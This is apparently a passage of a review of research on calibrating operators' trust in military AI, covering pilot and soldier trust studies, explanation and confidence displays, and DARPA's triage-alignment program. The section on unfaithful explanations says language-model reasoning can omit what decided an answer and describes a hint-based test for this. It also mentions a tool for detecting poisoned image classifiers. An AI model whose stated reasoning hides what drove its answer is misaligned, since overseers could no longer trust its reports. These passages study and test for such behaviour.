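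Sensor data can also be lost for ordinary reasons. In the F-16 study, the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal from the wristbands, and experimenters' mistakes lost more data. Scielzo and Lin still found a statistically significant change in pilots' heart readings around when they learned whether a decision had been right. But the average difference was only 0.02, on a logarithmic scale on which readings typically varied by almost 0.3, and surprise would explain the change as well as trust does.

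### Pilots who watch software fly

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program developed software to fly an aircraft in a dogfight, or close-range air combat. While the software manoeuvred, the pilot would act as a mission commander and manage other tasks. The pilot would spend the whole fight watching the software if they trusted it too little, and might miss the moment to take over if they trusted it too much.

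SoarTech led the trust research in the program's first phase, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the team modelled pilots' trust from their interactions with the system and from physiological data. The team had not yet measured calibration; its next step was to compare the modelled trust with what the software could do.

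Taylor's presentation the following year described a virtual-reality cockpit, built by SoarTech, that showed pilots the software's estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds, among other cues. Pilots found some of the cues useful, but the win estimate was difficult to compute, and Taylor noted that it had to be reliable to be useful. The estimate is a version of P_auto, which researchers need to tell whether a pilot who leaves the software in control is overtrusting it or making a good decision.

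The Iowa laboratory studied the question in flight. Test pilots flew in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. *Automating Flight Control* explains that the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. DARPA was considering measures of where pilots pointed their heads, as well as a measure used for self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

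*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment by researchers at the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace. Over nine scenarios, nine pilots each managed a mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these indicators with conventional trust ratings.

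They could measure trust in real time and in flight, which is an advance on a laboratory questionnaire. But they left for later work whether that trust was appropriate, too high or too low. A count of disengagements has the same weakness as the acceptance rate, because it doesn't show whether the pilot prevented a crash or interrupted a good manoeuvre by taking over.

The laboratory's L-29s later spent thirty days at Edwards Air Force Base in California supporting Have Fortitude, a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. One of the test pilots, Kyle Smith, was also a doctoral student at Iowa. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, partly funded by the DARPA program, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the software and their other tasks.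 The pilots flew real combat manoeuvres with agents that only appeared to be in control. With the attention system on, they did better at their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

The gain in task performance is useful in itself, but the rise in trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. Because the autonomy was simulated, the flights also could not test whether pilots would catch a real dogfighting agent's mistakes.

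### One unreliable drone among four

A pilot who commands several drones has to decide how much to trust each one. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Keller and Rice found that errors by one automated aid lowered people's trust in other aids that worked well. Psychologists call this the pull-down or contagion effect. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether the effect applies to fighter pilots. Dolan (2024) describes their study for the news site PsyPost in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*.

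Mator and Piper's planning slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe an experiment in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four drones under their command. In four of the scenarios, one drone made an error by falling behind the formation, then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the radio. At the end, the pilot chose one drone to strike an important ground target.

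The pilots' trust in the three reliable drones did not fall significantly. Lyons and colleagues also gave some drones a different model name, to see whether pilots would blame only the faulty model, but this made no clear difference. The unreliable drone did increase the pilots' mental workload.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent in pilots. A study of thirteen people can miss all but fairly large effects, and Lyons told PsyPost that the finding needs replication. The error was also mild. A drone that lags and catches up is unlikely to frighten a pilot as much as one that attacks the wrong vehicle.

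Whether pilots should keep trusting the other drones is also debatable. Mator and Piper call it ideal when operators judge each machine by its own record. That is right if the fault is local, such as a damaged engine. But drones of the same model may well run the same learned software, and if low sun causes one of them to misjudge its position, the other three will probably do the same. In that case, a pilot who loses some trust in all four is right. Researchers running a calibration study would therefore need to specify what caused the error before they could score the pilot's response.

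### The Center for Calibrated Trust

In 2023 the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* reported that the institute would coordinate partners inside and outside the department, which could include industry. The center was meant to address the lack of established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, which Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD center to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems* describes.

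On 11 April 2025 the center published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. According to the summary *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it gives recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust, which makes sense because a tester who measures only one of them can't assess calibration.

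The Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey did the center's measurement work on weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six kinds of event:

- a table-top wargame (13 soldiers);
- demonstrations of drones that drop munitions (10);
- a virtual battlefield (26);
- mock battles between units, with simulated munitions (18);
- an exercise in which engineers linked new weapons and sensors through one network (23);
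- live-fire trials of an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot (24).

Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones seemed too general for battle. Soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" on matters such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found four groups. Three were understandable: whether the machine follows the plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were positive about trust but counted against it in the model. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing questions that asked about two things at once.

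The researchers responsible for measuring soldiers' trust in armed robots deserve credit for publishing this, but it means that two years into the effort they still had no questionnaire they could rely on. They may learn more from the recordings they made during a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock battles, using recorders on uniforms and cameras on operators' chests. They were still analysing those recordings in 2025.

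The live-fire trials came closest to testing calibration, because the researchers assigned soldiers to groups in which the drone performed better or worse. Calibrated trust should differ between those groups. The trials ended when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers finished a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues expected future funding to pay for a full interpretation of the data. It is unclear whether the center is still operating in late 2026.

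### Small samples and simulated danger

The most obvious objection to this research is that it tests very few people. Soldiers and pilots are scarce and busy, so researchers test each of them repeatedly. Testing seven soldiers in seventeen scenarios, for example, shows more about how those seven respond, but it can't show how other people would. Large, unsurprising findings, such as that people trust a system more when it gives them good advice, deserve the most confidence.

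Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but participants in a simulator are in no physical danger. A pilot's trust rating there may reflect an opinion about the software more than a willingness to risk a life on it. Researchers can't simply correct for this because they don't know which way it biases the results. Participants might hand over control more readily when nothing is at stake, or being in a laboratory might make them watch the machine more closely.

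Live trials reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the L-29, the AI's commands reached the controls through a safety pilot, so the test pilot was partly trusting a colleague. The Army's live-fire trials exposed soldiers to real hardware failures, but the targets were static and could not fire back.

### Raising trust instead of calibrating it

A program meant to calibrate trust can end up raising it instead. Vendors have an interest in higher trust, and a ministry wants value from what it has bought. Policy language also encourages the shift. The Pentagon's responsible AI strategy has a tenet on "warfighter trust", and the aim, as Mezzacappa and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure" that trust through training, testing and monitoring. The goal in the same passage is AI that is trustworthy as well as trusted, but a manager who has to show progress may find it easier to report a rising trust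 score.

Sometimes more trust is the right goal. The US Air Force has a system that briefly takes control of an F-16 to stop it from flying into the ground. If the system works well and pilots switch it off because they dislike its interruptions, some will die in crashes it would have prevented. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) drew on test pilots to identify the qualities of the system that could increase trust and so reduce crashes. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) examined how culture, organization and the automation's capabilities affected test pilots' trust in the same system. Both are case studies of people whose job is to evaluate new aircraft systems, so squadron pilots might respond differently.

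Raising trust in that system is justified only if tests of the machine show that it works. Without such evidence, higher trust could just as easily cause deaths. Taylor acknowledges that calibration must sometimes mean telling users to trust a system less, and calls this counterintuitive. A simple way to check any trust study is to see whether it includes a condition in which trust ought to fall. Hartzler and colleagues included one, with their bad flight paths, and so did Scielzo and Lin.

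These experimenters could tell whether trust was misplaced because they had planted the errors. In combat, nobody has a list of the software's errors, so a display meant to correct a pilot's trust during a fight must rely on an estimate of how well the software is performing at that moment. If the software supplies that estimate, the pilot also has to decide whether to trust the estimate.

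## Explanations and confidence displays as a basis for trust

Designers often try to calibrate trust by showing operators the reasons for a system's actions or its confidence level. The argument is that operators with this information will rely on the system only when they should. Suppose a drone's software labels a vehicle as a tank and highlights the part of the image that led to the label. The operator has some reason to accept the label if the highlight covers a gun barrel, but can reject it if the highlight covers a telegraph pole behind a lorry.

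This only works if the highlight looks different when the software is wrong. The highlighted pixels must also be the ones that produced the label, and the operator needs enough time and knowledge to interpret the highlight.

### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the program's goal as AI that can explain its rationale, characterize its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of the software's findings to pursue and operators deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

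The program started from an apparent trade-off, in which the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to explain. Eleven teams tried to reduce it in several ways:

- changing a neural network so that it learns features people recognize, or adding a part that generates explanations;
- using models with a structure people can read, such as a list of rules;
- treating the system as a black box, varying its inputs and fitting a simpler model that roughly reproduces its answers.

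A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons in a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The team's software could then justify the label "bicycle" by listing the parts it had detected.

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can show whether an explanation works, so the teams had to test explanations on people. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, gave them a template with four conditions. Participants used the new system with full explanations, partial explanations, or none, or they used a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of explaining, while comparing it with the standard system shows whether a team gave up accuracy to make its software explainable.

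The teams measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour, did their task better and knew when to trust the system. Only the last two measures bear directly on the argument, because an operator can like an explanation and still accept a wrong label.

By 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for example online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the DARPA manager responsible for the program, lists the main findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This matches the argument's prediction, but the slides don't give the size of the effect or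 how much it varied between teams.

In one of the program's medical studies, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built software that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing similar images from its training. Radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. Being able to predict the answer is not enough, because a doctor still has to work out whether it is right.

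### The Army's transparency model

Researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory worked on what an operator's display should contain. In 2014 they set out the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts the information into three levels:

- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals and plan.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is the outcome it projects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

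For example, a robot carrying supplies might show that it is turning left, that it chose this route to save time, and that it will probably arrive with half its battery left.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment based on this model and designed in consultation with Australian defence. Each of 131 students completed 200 simulated missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, concealment and fuel. The high-transparency display added the software's calculations and projected results, so a careful participant could see when the software had overlooked rain or misjudged its effect.

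The results below are for the participants who saw no confidence information. The last row follows from the other two.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Good decisions per 100 missions | about 82 | about 87 |

Participants with the fuller display also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. But nearly all of the gain came from accepting more of the correct recommendations. They caught almost no more of the software's mistakes, even though those mistakes were visible on the screen. The failure to catch more mistakes matters more to a commander worried about attacking the wrong vehicle.

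In 20 practice missions without the software, these participants had chosen the right vehicle 84% of the time. The comparison is rough because people improve with practice, but it suggests that the software with the basic display didn't help them.

Other experiments had conflicting results on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people were best at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they saw all three levels. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice.

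The amount of detail may explain some of this. The 2018 paper also describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy with help from a software agent called RoboLeader. The agent suggested changing route either without a reason, with a reason ("Dense Fog ahead"), or with a reason and the age of the report ("Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour"). When participants knew little about the alternative route, adding the reason made them less complacent and better at choosing routes. Adding the age as well removed the benefit, perhaps because it was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago could have cleared or thickened.

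Participants reported more trust under the two conditions where they performed worse, so a designer who had measured only trust would have chosen one of the worse displays.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes reduced it. The results for trust were inconsistent. In one study trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display included the agent's reasoning but not when it added uncertainty. The model is a useful checklist of what a display could show, but designers can't determine from these results how much of it to show.

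### Systems that report how sure they are

A confidence level takes less time to read than an explanation, which makes it attractive for a cockpit. McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display on 30 instructor pilots in their 2006 study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its continually updated confidence level.

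The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for the argument, because the participants were experienced pilots and the benefit appeared in their flying. But some of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

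To deserve this kind of attention, a confidence level should be calibrated. About 80% of the cases marked 80% sure should be right, and the same should hold for every other figure. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p. Checking this takes many cases, because even a perfectly calibrated system could easily get anywhere from 72 to 88 right out of 100 answers marked 80% sure.

A confidence figure can be calibrated without helping an operator decide which answers to reject. For example, software that is right on 75% of missions would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every answer 75% sure.

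The student experiment shows a milder version of this problem. About half of the participants also saw each of the software's recommendations labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and made the labels exactly right, so 45 of every 50 highly confident recommendations were correct, as were 30 of every 50 somewhat confident ones. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, workload or trust.

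Participants paid attention to the confidence displays. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations when the software was somewhat confident, but only 64% when it was highly confident. They also rejected more of the right recommendations when confidence was lower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Participants also had little to gain from using the confidence ratings. Judging by this group's practice scores, a participant who accepted every highly confident recommendation and ignored the software on the other missions would have made about 86 good decisions in 100. The group made about 85. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that the aid in McGuirl and Sarter's study was right 89% of the time at high confidence and only 25% at low confidence. A pilot in that study could do well by doing the opposite of low-confidence advice. Confidence displays therefore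 seem most likely to help when they identify cases in which the system is usually wrong.

More recent evidence is also discouraging. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding ship collisions in a simplified simulation. Showing the aid's confidence beside its recommendations brought no benefit.

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, SoarTech tried a display for dogfights that showed the estimated chance of winning and whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive. It also warned of hard turns a few seconds ahead. Some pilots wanted the offensive-or-defensive cue only when they were on the defensive. The autonomous software revised its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down for people to follow it.

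Taylor concluded that the win estimate should probably combine the software's own assessment with a third-party assessment based on past performance in similar situations. This partly addresses whether a pilot should trust software to assess itself, since an outside assessor doesn't miss all the same things. But past performance is a poor guide when an opponent does something new.

DARPA (2019) announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning program to build learning systems that continuously assess their own performance, because changes in weather or lighting can alter how well a machine works. Field (2019) quotes the program's manager, Jiangying Zhou, who wanted a machine that could tell its user, "I don't have a lot of experience in those conditions." The system would also report its strategy and its chance of success. DARPA awarded contracts totalling $21 million to SRI International,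 Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems in autumn 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)*.

Researchers have since tested self-assessment on an uncrewed aircraft with learned behaviour. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes a score for how well the aircraft can achieve outcomes its user specifies. In surveillance missions with several targets, the score reflected changes in the aircraft's ability.

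A system usually bases its confidence score on its training data or simulated missions. If the real conditions resemble neither, the score may be wrong when the operator most needs it. Testers should check calibration separately in unfamiliar conditions, because good results on ordinary missions can hide overconfidence on rare ones.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the system's answer. Some of the methods DARPA considered don't guarantee this. Gunning and Aha describe how engineers could train a second network, much as they train networks to caption images, to generate explanations without identifying the features that the original network used.

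Suppose the original network labels a vehicle as a tank because it is standing on sand, as most tanks in the training images were. The second network may still produce an explanation that mentions a gun barrel, because people usually identify tanks that way. If the image does show a barrel, the explanation describes the vehicle correctly but not how the original network reached its label. An operator would find the explanation persuasive and have no warning that the original network might mislabel a tank on grass.

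A simpler model fitted to a black-box system can similarly mislead people, because it may match the system's answers on the inputs engineers tried but differ on others.

Engineers can test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the features it mentions. If they paint out the gun barrel and the label doesn't change, the network didn't need the barrel, though it may have used both the barrel and the tracks when either would have been enough. Charles River Analytics, another of DARPA's teams, built its explanations from such experiments, systematically adding and removing concepts that people recognize and measuring the effect on the system's output.

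The same problem arises with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. A tester can check for this by putting a hint in a question and seeing whether the answer follows the hint while the reasoning never mentions it. Reasoning that fails this test is a poor basis for trust, even when it is fluent and the answer is right.

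Faithful explanations aren't enough to prevent misplaced trust either. In the student experiment, the fuller display showed the software's real calculations, including its mistakes, yet participants who saw it still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

### Explanations for developers and operators

Explanations have probably been more useful to developers than to operators. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has altered so that a hidden trigger causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the available automated detectors. Another technique, from the University of California, Berkeley, compared the evidence behind a prediction with evidence from training and corrected some errors. It raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% in telling similar aircraft apart.

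Developers have hours to examine an odd result and can run another test to check their interpretation. An operator in the student experiment had 25 seconds to choose a vehicle, and a pilot in a dogfight has less. The psychologists on DARPA's program thought users needed to explore how a system behaves, especially in borderline cases, before they could judge when to trust it. That exploration would be hard to do during a mission.

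Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) looked back on their part in the program and concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to the scenario in which they are used. This supports Tate's objection to "building in" trust, since a display designed for one user may not help another.

In experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people who chose the display's level of transparency themselves used the software no more accurately than people with a fixed level.

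Explaining the system before the mission starts may work better. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told some participants in advance which features of the situation the collision-avoidance aid used. Those participants followed its advice more often and performed better. Following advice more often improves results whenever an aid is right more often than its user, so this doesn't show that they caught more of its mistakes. But it suggests that armed forces could move some explanations from the cockpit to training, where people have time to ask questions.

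## Agreement with human values and law as a basis for trust

An explanation or a confidence level can help an operator catch a machine's mistakes only if there is a right answer to compare its output with. Some military decisions have no right answer. A medic with two dying patients and time to treat one may choose the patient with better odds, the younger one, or the one from the medic's own unit, and equally experienced medics will disagree. For such decisions, some defence researchers base trust on values. They argue that people should delegate to a machine if it decides as a trusted person would, or as law and ethics require.

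These two standards can conflict, because trusted people sometimes break the law. DARPA's largest effort has followed the first standard, while Australian researchers have focused on the second.

### Medical triage without a right answer

In 2022 DARPA launched a program called In the Moment to test agreement with human values as a basis for trust in battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone. Under DARPA's plan, researchers would describe how a person makes decisions using a few measurable attributes, such as willingness to take risks, and tune an algorithm to match. They would then show triage professionals decisions made by the tuned algorithm, an untuned algorithm and a human professional, without saying which was which, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

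The program's goal has since shifted. In 2023 DARPA wanted algorithms whose attributes were "aligned with trusted humans". The current program page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, describes the goal as finding out whether alignment "to individual humans" makes those humans more willing to delegate. The person deciding whether to delegate may be a novice, so an algorithm that matches that person may copy judgment that others have less reason to rely on than a respected trauma surgeon's.

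The page now also calls these machines "super intelligence". The program's early published experiments used open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which were small even at the time.

### Giving a language model a medic's priorities

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes those experiments. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 short triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well) and utilitarianism. The writer of each scenario labelled the possible answers high or low on an attribute. In one scenario, an ambulance worker has just loaded a wounded robber when a colleague reports that the shopkeeper the robber shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Driving off with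 the robber counts as high on continuing care, and unloading him counts as low.

The researchers didn't retrain the models. They wrote a prompt that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves. They then asked the model each question five times with the "high" prompt and five times with the "low" one. If the target was high, each option's score was

score = votes under the high prompt − votes under the low prompt.

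Suppose option A gets three votes under the high prompt and five under the low one, while B gets two and none. Subtracting the low-prompt votes from the high-prompt votes gives A a score of −2 and B a score of +2, so the system picks B. This corrects for a model's tendency to choose A regardless of the prompt. Without the subtraction, taking five votes under the target prompt worked no better than asking once.

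Without a prompt about attributes, the best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the answer that matched a high target 49% of the time, about what chance would give. The prompt raised this to 80%, and the voting raised it to 83%. For low targets the figures were 51%, 76% and 86%. Falcon 7B, averaged over high and low targets, never did better than chance.

These percentages measure agreement with the scenario writers' labels, which at least one other researcher reviewed. Hu and colleagues meant the labels to be obvious, but some are debatable. In one scenario, six casualties arrive and the medic has an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients well and leave three to the assistant, or the two can treat all six together, giving each patient a moderate chance of survival. The first option is labelled as high risk aversion. If "moderate" means 50%, and the split gives three patients a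 90% chance and three a 10% chance, both options save three people on average and the split makes the total more predictable. That makes the label defensible, but a medic who thinks about each patient could just as reasonably call it cautious to leave nobody with a 10% chance.

Kitware, the company that led this work, later changed the method. In its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute instead of choosing an option itself, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the target. If a medic's target for some attribute is 0.8 and the model rates two options 0.9 and 0.3, the system selects the first. The choice is easier to audit because a reviewer can see which rating decided it, although the ratings still come from the model.

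### Whether people delegate to a machine that decides as they do

Matching an algorithm to an attribute is only useful to DARPA if people then delegate to it. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, report a series of attempts to show this. They described each person's answers as a probability distribution, because two medics with the same average may differ in how much they vary from case to case. They then compared the medic's distribution P with the algorithm's distribution Q, using a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

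JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q.

D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, so the result is zero when the medic and the algorithm have identical distributions. The researchers estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. They had about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next, and used statistical smoothing to fill in the rest.

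In the earlier of these studies, 32 medics, nurses, paramedics and emergency physicians judged algorithms on how much they prioritized the number of lives saved and survivors' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then ran a new study with shorter scenarios, added injury-severity scores and showed participants the options the algorithm had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives but not for quality of life. When the researchers reanalyzed the same data with a new way of scoring people's attributes, both relationships appeared.

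Each change had sensible reasons. But researchers who revise a measure after seeing that it failed to predict trust can't confirm that the revised measure works with the same data. They need new participants and a scoring method fixed in advance.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the program's evaluation team, reports a larger test with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Each participant saw decisions by an algorithm matched to them, an untuned one and a mismatched one. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When forced to choose, participants picked the matched algorithm over the untuned one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the program raised its goal for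 this preference from 60% to 85% for its second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity.

The two results are compatible, because a slight preference can decide most choices if it is consistent. But a forced choice between two algorithms doesn't show that anyone wants to hand over the decision. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports an experiment outside the DARPA program in which participants could also check the AI's work or reject its help. They delegated fully in 12% of trials. Even when they rated their trust as high, they kept control 79% of the time. A medic might prefer the matched algorithm to the untuned one and still want to make every decision personally.

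British scientists have repeated the experiment with DARPA's methods. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026) describes trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025, in which participants judged an AI "medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own. Dstl had not yet published results. Participants learned only afterwards that they had been judging an AI, which kept prejudice about machines out of the comparison. However, this means the trials measure willingness to delegate to a like-minded decision-maker without knowing whether it is a human or a machine, whereas medics in the field would know it was a machine.

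### What agreement leaves out

One of the program's own pilot studies raises a clear concern about the method. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage decisions to 263 people recruited online, none with medical training. When an algorithm made the same choice as a participant, the odds that the participant gave it a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The participants had no expertise in triage, so agreement with them was little evidence of an algorithm's competence. The result is also slightly inflated, because some of the trust questions asked whether the algorithm decided as the participant would.

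Cohn and colleagues nevertheless use the alignment score to measure trustworthiness, and Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents such a score as a way to establish appropriate trust. Tate's definition requires a trustworthy system to do its job well. An algorithm that perfectly matched an incompetent medic would get the highest possible alignment score but would not meet this requirement.

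The program's defenders reasonably reply that they intend alignment only for decisions where trained people disagree and no answer is correct. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as AI "beyond competence", meaning that the machine must already be competent. Similarly, a hospital checks that a surgeon is qualified before a patient asks whether the surgeon shares their priorities.

Real triage mixes judgments of value with judgments of fact. Suppose one algorithm shares a medic's priorities exactly but misjudges the injuries in 20 cases out of 100, and so treats the wrong patient. Another misjudges the injuries in 2 cases and has different priorities in 5 more. A medic who knew all the facts would endorse 80 of the first algorithm's decisions and 93 of the second's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person weighs an agent's values against its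 accuracy and the actions open to it, so delegating one kind of task can be right even when the values differ considerably. The published triage experiments varied how far the algorithms agreed with participants but not the algorithms' medical competence, so they can't show whether medics would notice that a like-minded algorithm was bad at its job.

A few attributes are also unlikely to capture a person's judgment. A worker who unloads the robber may care little about continuity of care or a great deal about who deserves help. The list of attributes has also kept changing, and by the time of McVay and colleagues' slides it included concern for personal safety and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. The evaluation team can reply that in a virtual-reality test, people's attribute scores predicted the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated.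 This is useful evidence that the attributes describe something stable, but it doesn't show that they cover what would matter in an unusual case, such as a patient who refuses treatment.

An algorithm that faithfully copies a medic's values can also copy the medic's faults. Two of the attributes are merit focus, which favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation, and affiliation focus, which favours patients from the medic's own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows wounded soldiers to be prioritised for treatment only for urgent medical reasons. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy breaks that rule, and an algorithm tuned to that medic would break it more consistently. Designers could avoid this by leaving such preferences out or by applying them only to patients with comparable injuries, which is how Dstl describes affiliation focus. Either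 way, they need a standard other than the medic's own values to decide which preferences to copy.

### ASIMOV and the difficulty of a situation

DARPA's ASIMOV program (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) set out to build benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. For example, a drone faces an easier test when the target is a lone tank in a desert than when the tank is beside a clinic and people are running from both. With an agreed scale of difficulty, a commander could limit the drone to situations no harder than those it had handled well in tests.

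The scale would need somebody to decide what makes a situation hard. Counting civilians is fairly easy, but one civilian who may be carrying ammunition could present a harder case than fifty who clearly aren't. The share of military lawyers who disagree about a case might be a better measure, though it would miss cases where they all agree and are wrong. It is unclear how far the program got with these problems, or whether it was still running in late 2026.

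### Australia's Method for Ethical AI in Defence

Australian researchers tried to influence how developers build a system, rather than score its decisions. In mid-2019, 104 people from 45 organizations met in Canberra to discuss ethical AI for defence. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which the defence department published in 2021, sets out the results. By its own account, the document represents the views of participants and stakeholders, not the position of the department or the Australian government.

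Participants proposed 84 statements on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them and voted. The organizers kept statements that had enough evidence and that more than 80% of voters agreed with, then combined them with advice from defence officials and existing ethical frameworks. They arrived at five "facets", each with a question:

- responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
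- governance: how do people control it?
- trust: how can people trust it?
- law: how can they use it lawfully?
- traceability: how do they record its actions?

Devitt and colleagues call the results evidence-based, but the evidence ranged from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed research, and only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform. The facets are best read as a list of subjects that informed people thought important. Participants had found that existing principles could contradict each other, so the organizers offered three tools instead of writing another set of principles.

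In the checklist, developers describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it works with its operators and how they will prevent misuse. They also state which ethical framework they are using, which experts they have consulted and how they will test the system. The risk matrix is a table that lists a risk rating, an action, a deadline and a person responsible for each ethical issue. For larger programs with ethical risk above a threshold that the document doesn't specify, a contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. This plan covers mostly the same topics in more detail and schedules legal and ethical tests at design milestones. The published version is a draft that Defence had not approved for use.

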